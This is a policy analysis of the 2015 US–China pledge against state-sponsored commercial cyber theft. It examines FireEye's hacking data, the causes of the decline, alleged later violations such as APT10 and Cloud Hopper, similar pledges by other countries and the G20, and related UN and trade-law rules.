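- **"cyber-enabled theft"**: Only theft by computer counts. The wording doesn't cover an employee who carries out files on paper, or a company that buys a rival to get its technology.
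- **"intellectual property, including trade secrets or other confidential business information"**: This part is broad. It protects designs and formulas, but also price lists and negotiating plans.
- **"with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors"**: The purpose of the theft decides whether it breaks the promise. A government that takes the same file for its air force has kept its word.

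Xi had offered more in a speech in Seattle three days earlier. He said China's government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form", or "encourage or support such attempts by anyone". Unlike the agreed text, that would have covered insiders as well as hackers, and encouragement as well as help.

At the press conference, the two presidents also discussed what a government owes when its citizens do the hacking. According to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but he wanted Xi's assurance that the state was not sponsoring the theft and would enforce the law when it learned of hacking by private citizens. The pledge does not cover enforcement against private citizens, but elsewhere in the fact sheet both sides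 partly address it by agreeing to answer each other's requests for information and cooperate with investigations.

The governments also set up a hotline, a group of experts on norms, and a twice-yearly dialogue between ministers, which would review how quickly and how well each side answered requests. Nobody had the job of checking whether either government was keeping the main promise, and the text set no penalty for breaking it. Obama said separately that the question was now whether "words [are] followed by actions" and that he would use sanctions if necessary.

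### The exemption for security spying

The pledge left the two governments free to spy on each other for military and political purposes. They could also hack companies for those purposes, for example by stealing fighter jet designs from a defence contractor. Earlier in 2015, the United States had discovered the theft of about 22 million records on government employees and applicants from its Office of Personnel Management. The theft was among the most damaging intrusions the country had suffered, but the pledge would not have covered it because the records were useful to spies rather than companies.

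Washington wanted this exemption because it does the same kind of spying. Obama said at the press conference that the United States does not hack for commercial gain, but he did not deny that it spies on foreign companies. The United States holds that a state may collect economic intelligence for its own use but must not pass it to its companies. MIT Technology Review observes that few other countries would recognise this distinction. A country trying to catch up in technology gives up more by accepting it than one whose companies already lead and have less to gain from their rivals' secrets.

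Snowden's documents made the distinction harder to defend by describing NSA operations against foreign companies, including the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei. American officials replied that they had not given the results to American businesses. This may be true, but outsiders could not check it. The victim of a hack can sometimes see which files the intruder copied, but not who reads them afterwards. FireEye reports that the disclosures weakened whatever leverage the United States had to rebuke China. After the 2014 indictment, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* cited the disclosures as proof of American hypocrisy.

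Rollins and colleagues thought that China appeared to accept the American distinction for the first time in September 2015. If so, this was a diplomatic gain, because other governments could then hold China to it. Rollins and colleagues also reported that some observers doubted the deal reflected the intentions of the PLA, which had done much of the hacking.

The purpose test makes some breaches of the agreement nearly impossible to prove. FireEye often saw groups steal material, such as navigation technology, that could serve military, security or economic ends, and said it could not classify these thefts without knowing who used the data. AI training data would often raise the same difficulty, since a set of expert-written programming problems could improve a commercial model or a military one.

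### What FireEye counted

FireEye reviewed 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, it found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and 80 organisations in 25 other countries. One victim was a private Chinese conglomerate.

A chart in the study shows the number of "active" compromises in each month. Its scale runs from 0 to 80, but it doesn't print the monthly values, so everyone who quotes one has either estimated it by eye or asked FireEye. Press accounts seem to disagree partly because they quote different months, but their readings are compatible when put in order. The Washington Post's version, in China Digital Times' *Chinese Hacking Activity Despite Continued Threats* (2016), starts with February 2013, while FCW's *Chinese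 cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) and Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* both start with April 2014.

| Month | Active compromises | Reading by |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 | China Digital Times |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 | More than 70 | FCW, Dark Reading |
| December 2014 | 35 | Chua |
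| July 2015 | 40 | Dark Reading |
| August 2015 | 15 | Chua |
| September 2015 | 10 | Chua, MIT Technology Review |
| May 2016 | 3, or fewer than 5 | Chua, Dark Reading |

The chart's monthly figures must show how many networks the hackers were inside at the time, so a year-long break-in counts in about twelve months. Several of these accounts instead describe the figures as attacks or intrusions per month, which can't be right. The study found 262 compromises in 40 months, an average of six to seven new ones a month. At 70 a month, hackers would have reached that total in under four months.

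The curve can therefore fall either because hackers break in less often or because victims discover them and remove them, which more companies may have done after the publicity of 2013. The figures for the last few months are probably too low, because FireEye could not count intrusions that nobody had noticed by June 2016.

The hacking continued between September 2015 and June 2016, when 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. A FireEye analyst told FCW that the company had tracked about 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013. The 13 groups' victims included semiconductor companies, an American healthcare organisation and an American aerospace company. At one American technology company, hackers gathered files on navigation software into archives, apparently to steal them. However, none of the ten break-ins FireEye listed included a confirmed theft of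 business secrets after the pledge. In several, the hackers had only installed a way back in or collected passwords. These cases show that Chinese groups kept their access to companies, but they do not prove that the government broke its promise.

FireEye could see only its own customers' networks and the incidents it investigated, and it acknowledged that its view varied by region. It did not measure the value of what the hackers took. It also doubted that the government directed all 72 groups to the same degree, since they included contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals as well as soldiers.

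Still, FireEye had no obvious reason to invent a decline. It sold protection against such attacks, and its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity when the company announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff. The directors of the NSA and the CIA also reported less hacking from China that year. The Russian security company Kaspersky told Dark Reading that Chinese-speaking groups had gone silent in the United States and Britain after China made promises to each country.

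CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, at first reported the opposite. In October 2015 it announced that Chinese groups were still trying to break into its customers' networks, with the first attempt coming the day after the summit. By late 2016 its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch had changed his mind, and Chua quotes him calling the change in China's behaviour "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years". A competitor's reversal of its own finding is fairly strong evidence that visible hacking fell.

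### Why the hacking fell

The number of active compromises halved between April and December 2014, stayed roughly level until July 2015, then fell from about 40 to 10 over the next two months. About nine-tenths of the total decline, from just over 70 to about 3, had happened by the time Obama and Xi spoke.

The May 2014 indictment fits the timing of the first drop. James Lewis, a former US official at a Washington think tank, said in November 2015 that the indictments had "an amazing effect in China". It isn't obvious why, since the direct consequence for China was that five officers could no longer travel safely to countries that might extradite them. John Carlin, the assistant attorney general who oversaw the case, suggested in a talk at Harvard that China is a big, complicated country, and perhaps not everyone in its government had known what the hackers were doing or thought through what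 might follow. If he is right, the indictment worked partly because Xi learned from it what his own army was doing.

The sanctions threat fits the second drop better. Obama's order of April 2015 had no visible effect for several months, and the number fell only as his administration prepared to use it. Matt Tait, a British security researcher, marked US policy actions on FireEye's chart and found that the main turning points coincided with punitive steps. But the timing matches only loosely. By Chua's reading, most of the summer drop had happened before the press reported the sanctions plan on 30 August, so the threat can explain it only if Chinese officials had private warning. FireEye suggested a simpler possibility, that China reduced the hacking to avoid embarrassment during Xi's visit. If so, the prospect of a summit contributed to the drop, and a diplomatic meeting can restrain a government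 for a while before anyone has signed or announced anything.

Publicity by itself explains less, because the number of active compromises rose in the months after Mandiant's report. But FireEye believes the publicity gave the American government political support to confront China, so it probably made the later penalties easier to impose.

Many analysts give most of the credit to Xi's reforms. After taking power in late 2012, he began a campaign against corrupt officials, including officers who used military resources for private profit. In January 2015, the authorities put 16 senior officers under investigation. A hacking unit that sold its services to a state-owned company was an obvious target. Lewis himself told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that China was keeping the agreement "because they're trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption". Some of the hackers were also a threat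 at home. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* notes that groups attacking American companies had also attacked Chinese ones, and might have been building economic power outside Beijing's control.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the campaign lasted for years and would fit a decline at almost any point. The reform that most directly affected hackers put the PLA's cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force. It came on 31 December 2015, after nearly all of the decline.

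Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former US Justice Department official who had been sceptical of the deal, combined the domestic and foreign explanations in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016). He argued that Xi wanted to stop unauthorised hacking for his own reasons, and that American exposure helped him find it. He described this as closer to cooperation than coercion. His account would explain how such a large change could follow such small penalties, and it fits Carlin's remark.

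A less comforting explanation is that the hackers became harder to detect. Greg Austin, a researcher on Chinese cyber policy, believed that China had moved from "vacuum cleaner" collection to more precise theft. Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, imagined Chinese leaders telling their hackers to keep stealing what was worth stealing, but less obviously. Adam Segal, a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, written three years after the pledge, that much of the work had moved from the army to the more skilled hackers of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Segal argued that analysts should measure harm to American economic interests instead of counting attacks.

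A count of detected intrusions can't rule out that the hackers had become stealthier, because it would fall whether they were hiding better or attacking less. But some evidence suggests that stealth was not the only change. FireEye found no coordinated change in the tactics of the groups that remained active. One group that had broken into several American organisations stopped attacking targets in the United States but went on to attack others in Taiwan, India and Japan. Kaspersky saw Chinese attacks on Russian targets rise by 300 percent in two months. At least some hackers had therefore changed targets while remaining detectable, which helped American companies but not the new victims.

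### How much the pledge added

Most of the decline came before the pledge, so the pledge can have caused only a small part of it. Chua argues that it still made the decline faster and steadier. By his reading, active compromises fell from 35 to 15 (57 percent) in the nine months from December 2014 to August 2015, and from 10 to 3 (70 percent) in the next nine months, to May 2016.

This comparison is weak. The later fall involves seven networks, so misreading the chart by one or two would remove most of the difference. The comparison also depends on where the first period ends. If it ended in July 2015 instead of August, the number would have risen slightly during that period, from 35 to 40, and then collapsed before the pledge. The greater steadiness also means little, because a number close to zero has no room to swing by 10 or 20.

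Chua also looked for an effect in Hackmageddon, a public log of cyberattacks worldwide. The average number of recorded attacks per month rose by 16 percent from 2014 to 2015 but only 4 percent from 2015 to 2016. But the log doesn't separate Chinese attacks from others, and Chua concedes that the trend lines fit the data poorly. He also describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that compared attack trends with the dates of American policies and found little statistical evidence that the agreement changed anything.

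The pledge may still have helped keep the number low after it fell, an effect none of these methods would detect. It gave Xi a reason to discipline units that ignored him and gave American officials a promise to cite in meetings. The ministers' dialogue took place three times before Obama left office. Suzanne Spaulding, who led an American delegation to Beijing in June 2016, said her side raised the commitment in every conversation and told the Chinese it was watching.

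Most likely, American pressure and Xi's domestic aims both favored curbing commercial hacking in 2014 and 2015, and the pledge recorded a change that was already under way. China's leaders seem to have lost fairly little by giving up this hacking. Lewis described it as an insignificant loss for the country but "a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units". In the deterrence model set out earlier, the people who decided to stop the theft gained little from it, so a modest expected penalty was enough. A promise about AI training data would be harder to obtain if Chinese leaders believe that the data matters to the strength of the country as a whole.

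### Evidence that China broke the promise

The lull in Chinese commercial hacking did not last, or at least American officials stopped believing in it. But few of the public cases clearly broke the pledge. To do so, a theft had to take place after September 2015, involve the Chinese government, use hacking, and aim to help companies.

| Case | After the pledge? | State role alleged? | By hacking? | Business secrets? |
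|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three men linked to a Chinese security company, November 2017 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence officers accused of stealing jet engine designs, October 2018 | No, ended in May 2015 | Yes | Yes, with help from insiders | Yes |
| Theft from the chipmaker Micron, November 2018 | Partly | A state-owned company | Mostly by insiders | Yes |
| Two members of the hacking group APT10, December 2018 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
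| Hack of the hotel chain Marriott, discovered in 2018 | Partly | Suspected | Yes | Mainly guests' personal data |

The 2017 case included a clear example of commercial theft after the pledge. Prosecutors alleged that in January 2016 one of the men took files on satellite navigation technology from the American company Trimble. Private researchers had connected his employer to the Ministry of State Security, but prosecutors did not allege a government role. The pledge had also promised cooperation, but the United States brought the charges after asking China for help and receiving "no meaningful response".

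In the Micron case, the United States cut off the accused company, Fujian Jinhua, from American chip equipment in 2018, but a federal judge acquitted it of the criminal charges in 2024.

The APT10 case is the strongest example of an apparent violation of the agreement. The South China Morning Post's *Charges against Chinese nationals are likely only beginning* reports that the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, announced charges against two men on 20 December 2018 and said that China was not living up to its promises. Several allied governments joined the accusation. Prosecutors alleged that the men had worked in association with China's Ministry of State Security for twelve years and stolen confidential business information from companies in a dozen countries. If the allegations are true, only the intent to help Chinese companies would have to be inferred. No court has tested the evidence,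 because the men remained in China.

Other officials relied on intelligence they didn't publish. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in November 2018 that China was well outside the bounds of the agreement, but that the hacking had dropped sharply after 2015. The following month, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division told Congress about China's "relentless theft of U.S. assets", a phrase that covers far more than hacking. A US trade investigation had already concluded that intrusions in line with Chinese industrial policy were continuing. Segal reports that Australian researchers who interviewed officials and security companies found China "clearly, or likely to be, in breach" of its promises to the United States and two other countries.

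Some of these witnesses wanted to justify tariffs or a tougher China policy, and the public cases provide less evidence than their statements suggest. But the range of sources makes it likely that China's government had broken the promise by 2018. How often it did so, and whether it stole more or less than before 2015, is unknown. The dispute outlasted the administrations that began it, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) still listed hacking for illegitimate economic advantage among the two countries' main disagreements.

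### Whether the indictments failed

Goldsmith and Williams wrote in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018) that, judged on public evidence and by its stated aims, the strategy of charging Chinese hackers "appears to be a magnificent failure". They argued that it did China little harm compared with the gains from theft, which they put in the billions of dollars. They attributed the apparent slowdown in theft after 2015 to better concealment and to Xi's crackdown on freelancers. In their view, there was no norm against the theft, because it continued with little penalty.

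They also argued that indictments might do harm, because a government that publicly identifies a thief and then does nothing more shows other potential thieves that it can't or won't retaliate. The United States had threatened China with its 2015 sanctions order for over three years without using it against China for commercial hacking. According to a Washington Post report they cite, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked sanctions over the APT10 hacks in December 2018 because he feared derailing trade talks. This is the problem of half-hearted enforcement from the earlier model of deterrence.

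Defenders of the deal claim less for it than its critics sometimes suggest. Carlin presented indictments as one of several tools, including sanctions and diplomacy. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* called the pledge a potentially important first step and warned that China might backslide or choose other targets. The EastWest Institute's *The China-U.S. Cyber Spying Deal* (December 2016) argued that the agreement had helped make the dispute less political. Healey saw a benefit even if China had only become more professional, because its new approach was "much less escalatory" than having several uncoordinated groups break into the same network.

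Hinck and Maurer (2019), in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, took a position between the two. They counted 24 American cases against 93 foreign nationals since 2013, including some for online influence operations, and agreed that the charges had not hurt states enough to make them stop. But charges make an accusation more credible, because they require evidence that satisfies a grand jury or judge. They can also discourage freelance hackers who want to travel abroad, and they put on record what the United States considers unacceptable. Hinck and Maurer suggested that the first indictment seemed to achieve so much more than later ones because it was new and part of a wider campaign of pressure before a summit. As charges became routine, governments learned to expect them.

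The two sides disagree partly about what to compare the result with. Goldsmith and Williams hold China to the text of the pledge, which required state-sponsored commercial hacking to stop, and by that standard the agreement failed. Its defenders compare hacking before and after 2015, which suggests that American companies probably gained at least a year or two of relief from the most easily detected attacks, with little downside. The second comparison is more useful for deciding whether to try diplomacy again, but it depends on counts that leave out hackers skilled enough to avoid detection.

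Goldsmith and Williams also asked what China could promise that would be more explicit or enforceable than what Xi promised in 2015. Xi's Seattle speech had already offered more explicit wording, which covered theft in any form and ruled out encouraging it. Enforcement was harder. The United States could already legally impose sanctions, but doing so would have put its own companies' business in China at risk, as both governments knew.

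## The agreements that copied the 2015 pledge, and the G20 norm

The Obama administration was preparing sanctions when it obtained Xi's promise. Over the next two years, Britain, Germany, Australia and Canada obtained similar promises without any comparable public threat, and the G20 group of large economies adopted the idea as a general rule. These later commitments come closer to testing diplomacy on its own. China was willing to repeat the promise for little in return. It is harder to tell whether its behaviour changed, because nobody published a count of break-ins in those countries like the one FireEye published for the United States.

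### The British, Australian and Canadian pledges

Britain and China issued a joint statement on 22 October 2015, during Xi's state visit to Britain and less than four weeks after the Washington summit. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *UK-China Joint Statement 2015* (2015) announces a "golden era" in relations and covers topics including nuclear power, high-speed rail, tourist visas and the wildlife trade, with one sentence on commercial hacking. British spokespeople would not call the statement legally binding, according to The Register's *UK/China cyber security deal* (2015).

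China and the UK repeated the promise in June 2016, according to the UK Government's *China-UK High Level Security Dialogue* (2016). They also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious activity, and to create a way to escalate problems and regularly monitor progress.

Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, raised the theft of intellectual property with China's premier, Li Keqiang, in March 2017, and China agreed to the text of a pledge a month later, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Australia and China Agree to Cooperate on Cyber Security* (2017). Canada's pledge came that June, in a communiqué published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2017).

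| Parties | Date | Form | Forbidden act | Forbidden purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | 25 September 2015 | Separate summaries of a summit | "conduct or knowingly support" | Advantages "to companies or commercial sectors" |
| UK and China | 22 October 2015 | Joint statement | "conduct or support" | "competitive advantage" |
| G20 | 16 November 2015 | Leaders' communiqué | "conduct or support" | Advantages "to companies or commercial sectors" |
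| UK and China again | 13 June 2016 | Communiqué of a security dialogue | "conduct or support" | "commercial advantage" |
| Australia and China | 21 April 2017 | Joint statement of a security dialogue | "conduct or support" | "competitive advantage" |
| Canada and China | 22 June 2017 | Communiqué of a security dialogue | "conduct or knowingly support" | Advantages "to companies or commercial sectors" |

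Read literally, the British and Australian versions are slightly stricter than the American one. They omit "knowingly", which gives a government less room to plead ignorance of what its hackers were doing, and they don't specify who has to benefit from the theft. But this may just be looser drafting, and Turnbull's office described the Australian pledge as consistent with the American one. The American pledge and all its copies cover only hacking, which leaves out theft by insiders and probably the bulk collection of model output.

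China had its own reasons to want these meetings. In the British communiqué, the two sides promised to cooperate on pursuing fugitives and recovering assets. Australia reaffirmed that it would seek to ratify an extradition treaty, according to its foreign ministry's *High-Level Security Dialogue with China* (2017), and Canada discussed one too. Wang Yongqing, a senior official of the Communist Party commission that oversees China's police and courts, co-chaired all three dialogues. None of the texts describes the hacking pledge as given in exchange for help with fugitives. But China was in the middle of an anti-corruption campaign and would have valued that help. By 2017 it had already made the same hacking pledge to Washington and the G20, so it gave up almost nothing by repeating it.

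Tech Wire Asia's *China, Canada agree to cease state-backed cyber-espionage on each other* (2017) quotes an unnamed Canadian official as saying that Beijing would not have considered discussing the subject three or four years earlier.

### Germany's wait for a meeting

Germany was China's largest trading partner in Europe and had more economic weight than Britain, but it struggled to move from statements to negotiations. In 2014 the two governments decided to start consultations on cyber issues in early 2015. In October 2015 Angela Merkel told reporters that she wanted a pact against commercial hacking "very quickly", according to The Register's *China, Germany moving closer to no-hack pact* (2015). By March 2016 China had still not named anyone to negotiate with, according to the student who interviewed Merkel for the German Federal Government's *Video-Podcast der Bundeskanzlerin #20/2016*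 (2016).

The two governments issued a joint statement in June 2016 and again agreed to hold consultations. Eighteen months later, none had taken place. The German ambassador in Beijing, Michael Clauss, blamed a lack of sincerity on China's part. China Daily's *China refutes German ambassador's allegation on cyber security consultation* (2017) reports the foreign ministry's reply that China had repeatedly invited a German delegation, which never came, and that the two sides had discussed the matter at another meeting that June.

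The consultations took place in May 2018, more than three years after the original date. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint declaration from the fifth German-Chinese intergovernmental consultations* (2018) calls them the key forum for discussing cybercrime and includes violations of trade secrets among their subjects. By comparison, American and Chinese ministers met three times in the 16 months between the 2015 summit and Obama's departure. The threat of sanctions may be why those meetings happened on time, although the German delay alone can't show that pressure made the difference.

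### The G20 commitment at Antalya

The G20's leaders met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2015 and affirmed in their communiqué that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage (ICT stands for information and communications technology). The wording is close to that of the Obama–Xi pledge, but that pledge covered only the two governments' own conduct, whereas the G20 stated how every country should behave. By its terms, the rule protects Brazilian and Japanese companies as much as American ones.

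Burke (2021), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, argues that the G20 could hardly have adopted the norm without the bilateral deal. The United States had wanted an international norm all along, but by some estimates China was responsible for more than half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage, so a norm that excluded it would have missed most of the problem. Washington also had a better chance of persuading Xi in private talks than in a meeting with 18 other national leaders. Once the two largest powers agreed, their combined influence made it easier to bring in the rest, and the G20's broad membership gave the norm a legitimacy that a group of American allies could not have given it.

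The norm was possible because the United States and China agreed first, but this also made it fragile, because the two governments soon fell out. Burke offers several explanations for its erosion. China may never have meant to comply for long, or Xi may have seen the pledge as a personal promise to Obama that lapsed when Donald Trump took office. Or the norm may have eroded because neither leader defined the line between commercial and security hacking. Many new technologies have both civilian and military uses, so a Chinese official who steals one can sincerely regard the theft as security work.

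This last explanation looks strong, because China had rejected the line between national security and commercial interests before 2015, and American policy later blurred it. *Here to stay* (Hmaidi, 2023), a study for the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, reports that in 2014 China's ambassador to Washington asked how anyone could separate harm to one from harm to the other. Xi has since widened his government's definition of national security to include the economy and technology. Burke adds that the Trump administration also began to treat economic security as national security, which gave China a ready justification. *Careful what you wish for* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had already warned that the norm's ambiguities left a grey zone.

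### Whether China kept its promises outside the United States

The Australian researchers who judged China clearly or probably in breach of its promises worked for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Their September 2018 study covered the United States, Germany and Australia, using public records and interviews. Segal wrote the section on the United States. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), the institute's own summary, acknowledges that the amount of public evidence varied between countries.

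For the United States, the summary relies on the trade investigation mentioned earlier. For Germany, it cites an industry survey in which 53 percent of companies reported being affected by cyber espionage, with losses of €55 billion a year. But that figure covers all culprits, not just China. Germany's interior ministry named China, Russia and Iran as main sources of espionage and cyberattacks, so China plausibly caused some of the damage, but this doesn't show how much.

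The public evidence for Australia is even weaker. The costliest case in the summary is an attack that reportedly cost the mining company Rio Tinto £800 million, but the head of Britain's MI5 revealed it in 2012, five years before China made its pledge to Australia. The summary also mentions a hack of the Australian National University, which is not obviously a commercial target, and annual reports in which Australia's security service described commercial espionage without naming China. Officials may have told the researchers more in private. On the published evidence, it is reasonable to judge that China is "probably in breach" of its agreements with Germany and Australia, but that judgement is based mostly on China's wider record.

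The German findings also included a fall in attacks on German companies while Chinese investment in German high-tech firms rose, according to *China Launching More Sophisticated Cyber Attacks and Plans to Persist, Report Says*, from NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese government. China may have had less need to hack companies it could buy, in which case the pledge had little to do with the fall. The fall may also have been temporary. Hmaidi reports that 30 percent of German companies said they had been attacked from China in 2021 and 43 percent in 2022, though those figures don't separate state hackers from criminals.

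Commercial use is the hardest part to prove. *The cost of espionage* (2025), which the Australian Institute of Criminology produced with the security service, estimated that theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property cost Australia A$2.5 billion in 2023–24, plus about A$0.3 billion from insiders. Austin (2026) found no convincing method behind these figures and no case with an obviously serious result, such as a nationally important firm going bankrupt. The institute also didn't systematically examine how a foreign state turns stolen files into products, which takes skills that the files don't contain.

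Austin supposed for argument's sake that China was responsible for all A$2.8 billion, and put this at just over 0.001 percent of Australia's GDP of A$2.7 trillion. The correct figure is about 0.1 percent, which is still a modest share of the economy, and his objection about missing cases doesn't depend on the sum. But harm would also be hard to see if victims rarely learn who used their data, so his argument weakens confident claims of large losses more than it weakens the claim that theft took place.

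### Cloud Hopper and the accusations of December 2018

The clearest use of the new norm came in response to Operation Cloud Hopper, a campaign by APT10, the hacking group whose alleged members the United States charged in December 2018. The group broke into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. One break-in could give it access to many of a provider's customers, much as a compromised free tool later gave hackers a route into Mercor. ASPI's *Repository of Cases* traces the campaign back to at least 2016 and lists Fujitsu, Ericsson, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services among the companies affected.

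Australia knew about APT10 when it accepted China's promise in April 2017. That month its cyber security centre warned businesses that the group might reach them through their service providers, according to Computerworld's *Australia, China pledge cyber cooperation*. The hacking apparently continued. AFP's *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets* (2018) relayed a November 2018 report by Australian journalists that Chinese attacks on the country's companies had risen sharply that year and that China's Ministry of State Security was behind Cloud Hopper.

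A month later, within hours of the American charges, the Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018) stated that APT10 was acting for the Chinese ministry. It called on all countries, "including China", to uphold their commitments against commercial hacking. Britain and New Zealand also made formal statements. China denied supporting or directing the group.

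The earlier pledges made these accusations easier. Australia did not have to argue that commercial hacking was wrong, because China had already agreed that it was. Australia could also object to this hacking without condemning espionage in general, which it and its allies practise. The Strategist's *Espionage or interference?* interprets the statement as an attempt to separate acceptable spying on governments from unacceptable theft for companies, and notes that this was the only time Australia had formally blamed China for hacking. The opposition used the same standard. In *Attribution of Chinese Cyber-Enabled Commercial Intellectual Property Theft* (2018), Labor's foreign affairs spokeswoman, Penny Wong, cited both the G20 commitment and the 2017 pledge, so China could not expect a change of government to change the complaint.

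None of this stopped APT10. Hmaidi lists the group as active until 2022, and in March 2021 a security company accused it of trying to hack two Indian vaccine manufacturers, Bharat Biotech and the Serum Institute of India. The norm may have made China more careful or reduced the number of attacks, but no one can show this from public data. The accusers also imposed few consequences. American prosecutors charged two men they could not arrest, and the US Treasury blocked sanctions.

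Even in the Cloud Hopper case, the commercial purpose was inferred. ASPI scores each case in its repository out of 12 for how likely it is to be economic espionage, with up to three points each for the kind of victim, the kind of data, the hackers' record and the use made of the data. Cloud Hopper scores 10, or "high confidence", but its entry records "no concrete evidence" that the stolen data helped Chinese companies. ASPI gave it two of the three points for use because the data fitted China's industrial policies. A government that broke the norm can exploit this lack of evidence for as long as nobody sees how the companies that received the files used them.

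### Why the United Nations norms leave a gap

The G20 had to write its own rule against commercial theft because the United Nations did not have one. In May 2015 John Kerry, then US secretary of state, proposed five rules for states in cyberspace in a speech in Seoul, including a ban on commercial theft. That summer, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. These include Kerry's other four ideas in some form, but not the ban on commercial theft.

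States have kept the same eleven norms since then. A second UN expert group explained them in more detail in 2021, and a working group open to all UN members endorsed them that year. Another working group met until July 2025, when it agreed to set up a permanent forum for the talks. None of these groups added an explicit ban on hacking for commercial gain.

Some of the eleven norms come close to covering commercial hacking. Under one, states should not damage critical infrastructure, but copying a file usually leaves the victim's systems working. Under another, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" by computer. This would cover commercial hacking only if international law already prohibited it, which is disputed. The bilateral texts suggest that their drafters saw this gap. Australia and China agreed in one item to follow the UN experts'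 reports and in another not to steal business secrets. The second promise would have been unnecessary if the reports had plainly covered such theft.

International law does little to fill the gap. No general treaty forbids spying in peacetime. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, which international lawyers wrote in 2017 at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, concluded that espionage by computer does not in itself violate international law, although the method might. For example, an intrusion that wrecked the victim's machines could violate the sovereignty of the country they were in.

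Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that causes no damage can violate sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he could not derive a specific ban on cyber activity from the general principle of sovereignty, while France said in 2019 that a foreign state's cyberattack on French systems breaches its sovereignty. Copying an AI developer's dataset might therefore be unlawful on the French view and lawful on the British one. Neither view depends on whether the theft was meant to help a company or an army, so the distinction at the centre of the 2015 pledge is not an established part of the law of sovereignty. World trade law requires governments to protect trade secrets at home, but that duty does not clearly extend to their own spying abroad.

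### The silence of emerging economies

A norm requires that more than a few governments expect compliance. *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025) examined how eleven emerging economies in Asia and Latin America regard the problem. The study, also from ASPI, received funding from the US State Department, which has an interest in recruiting these countries. It found that most have cybersecurity strategies but do not treat theft from innovative companies as a major threat. Malaysia, which recognised the danger to business secrets in 2006, was an exception. No government of an emerging economy had spoken out diplomatically on the subject, and Indonesia, India and Brazil each left it off the agenda when they chaired the G20.

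Hackers also target countries whose governments stay silent. ASPI lists victims of Cloud Hopper in Brazil, India and South Africa, all G20 members, but lists only the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand as having blamed the group. After a campaign against Malaysian officials in 2020, the country's computer emergency team identified the hackers as APT40, a Chinese group, but the government went no further.

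Priyandita and Hogeveen report that commercial hacking quadrupled worldwide between 2015 and 2023. Better detection could explain part of the rise, since the figure depends on what victims and security companies notice and report. Even so, the figure doesn't support the idea that the G20 commitment reduced theft overall.

The study points to a weak culture of intellectual property protection and limited means of enforcement. Many of these governments strengthen their laws mainly to meet the conditions of trade agreements, and have trouble pursuing hackers in other countries. They may also see commercial hacking as a quarrel between Washington and Beijing, and think they have little to gain from offending either. By Finnemore and Hollis's reasoning about unchallenged practices, a government that stays silent about the theft of its own companies' secrets makes the practice look more normal.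 A country with vaccine formulas to protect has a reason to change its mind, but one whose companies mostly adapt other people's AI models has less reason to support a rule about training data, and might suspect that the rule was meant to keep it behind.

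## The 2020 US–China trade agreement's rules on trade secrets

China's promises from 2015 to 2017 were political commitments with no stated penalty. In January 2020 it signed a binding agreement with the United States, which by then had imposed tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of Chinese goods. The agreement's rules on trade secrets are much more detailed than the earlier pledges, and China has put many of them into law. But they mostly cover how China must deal with companies and individuals who steal secrets. They don't commit the Chinese government itself not to hack, and there is no good evidence that hacking fell after China signed.

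### The older duty under world trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) already had to protect trade secrets under Article 39 of its intellectual property agreement, TRIPS. Governments must give people and companies a legal way to stop others from acquiring, disclosing or using their secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must meet the usual conditions for a trade secret, including that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. Under a footnote, the rule also covers anyone who acquires information knowing that it was dishonestly obtained, or who is grossly negligent in not knowing. That would probably include a company that bought a stolen dataset from an extortion gang.

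According to the *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative's yearly intellectual property review, TRIPS was the first widely adopted agreement in this field with a procedure for settling disputes. The United States could therefore have tried to challenge Chinese hacking at the WTO, but it never did. One difficulty is that Article 39 requires governments to offer remedies under their own law, so a government that does this and also hacks companies abroad has arguably met its obligation. The United States would also have had to show intelligence to a panel, and China could have invoked the agreement's security exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) adds that some experts thought China's practices were too pervasive for the WTO's case-by-case approach.

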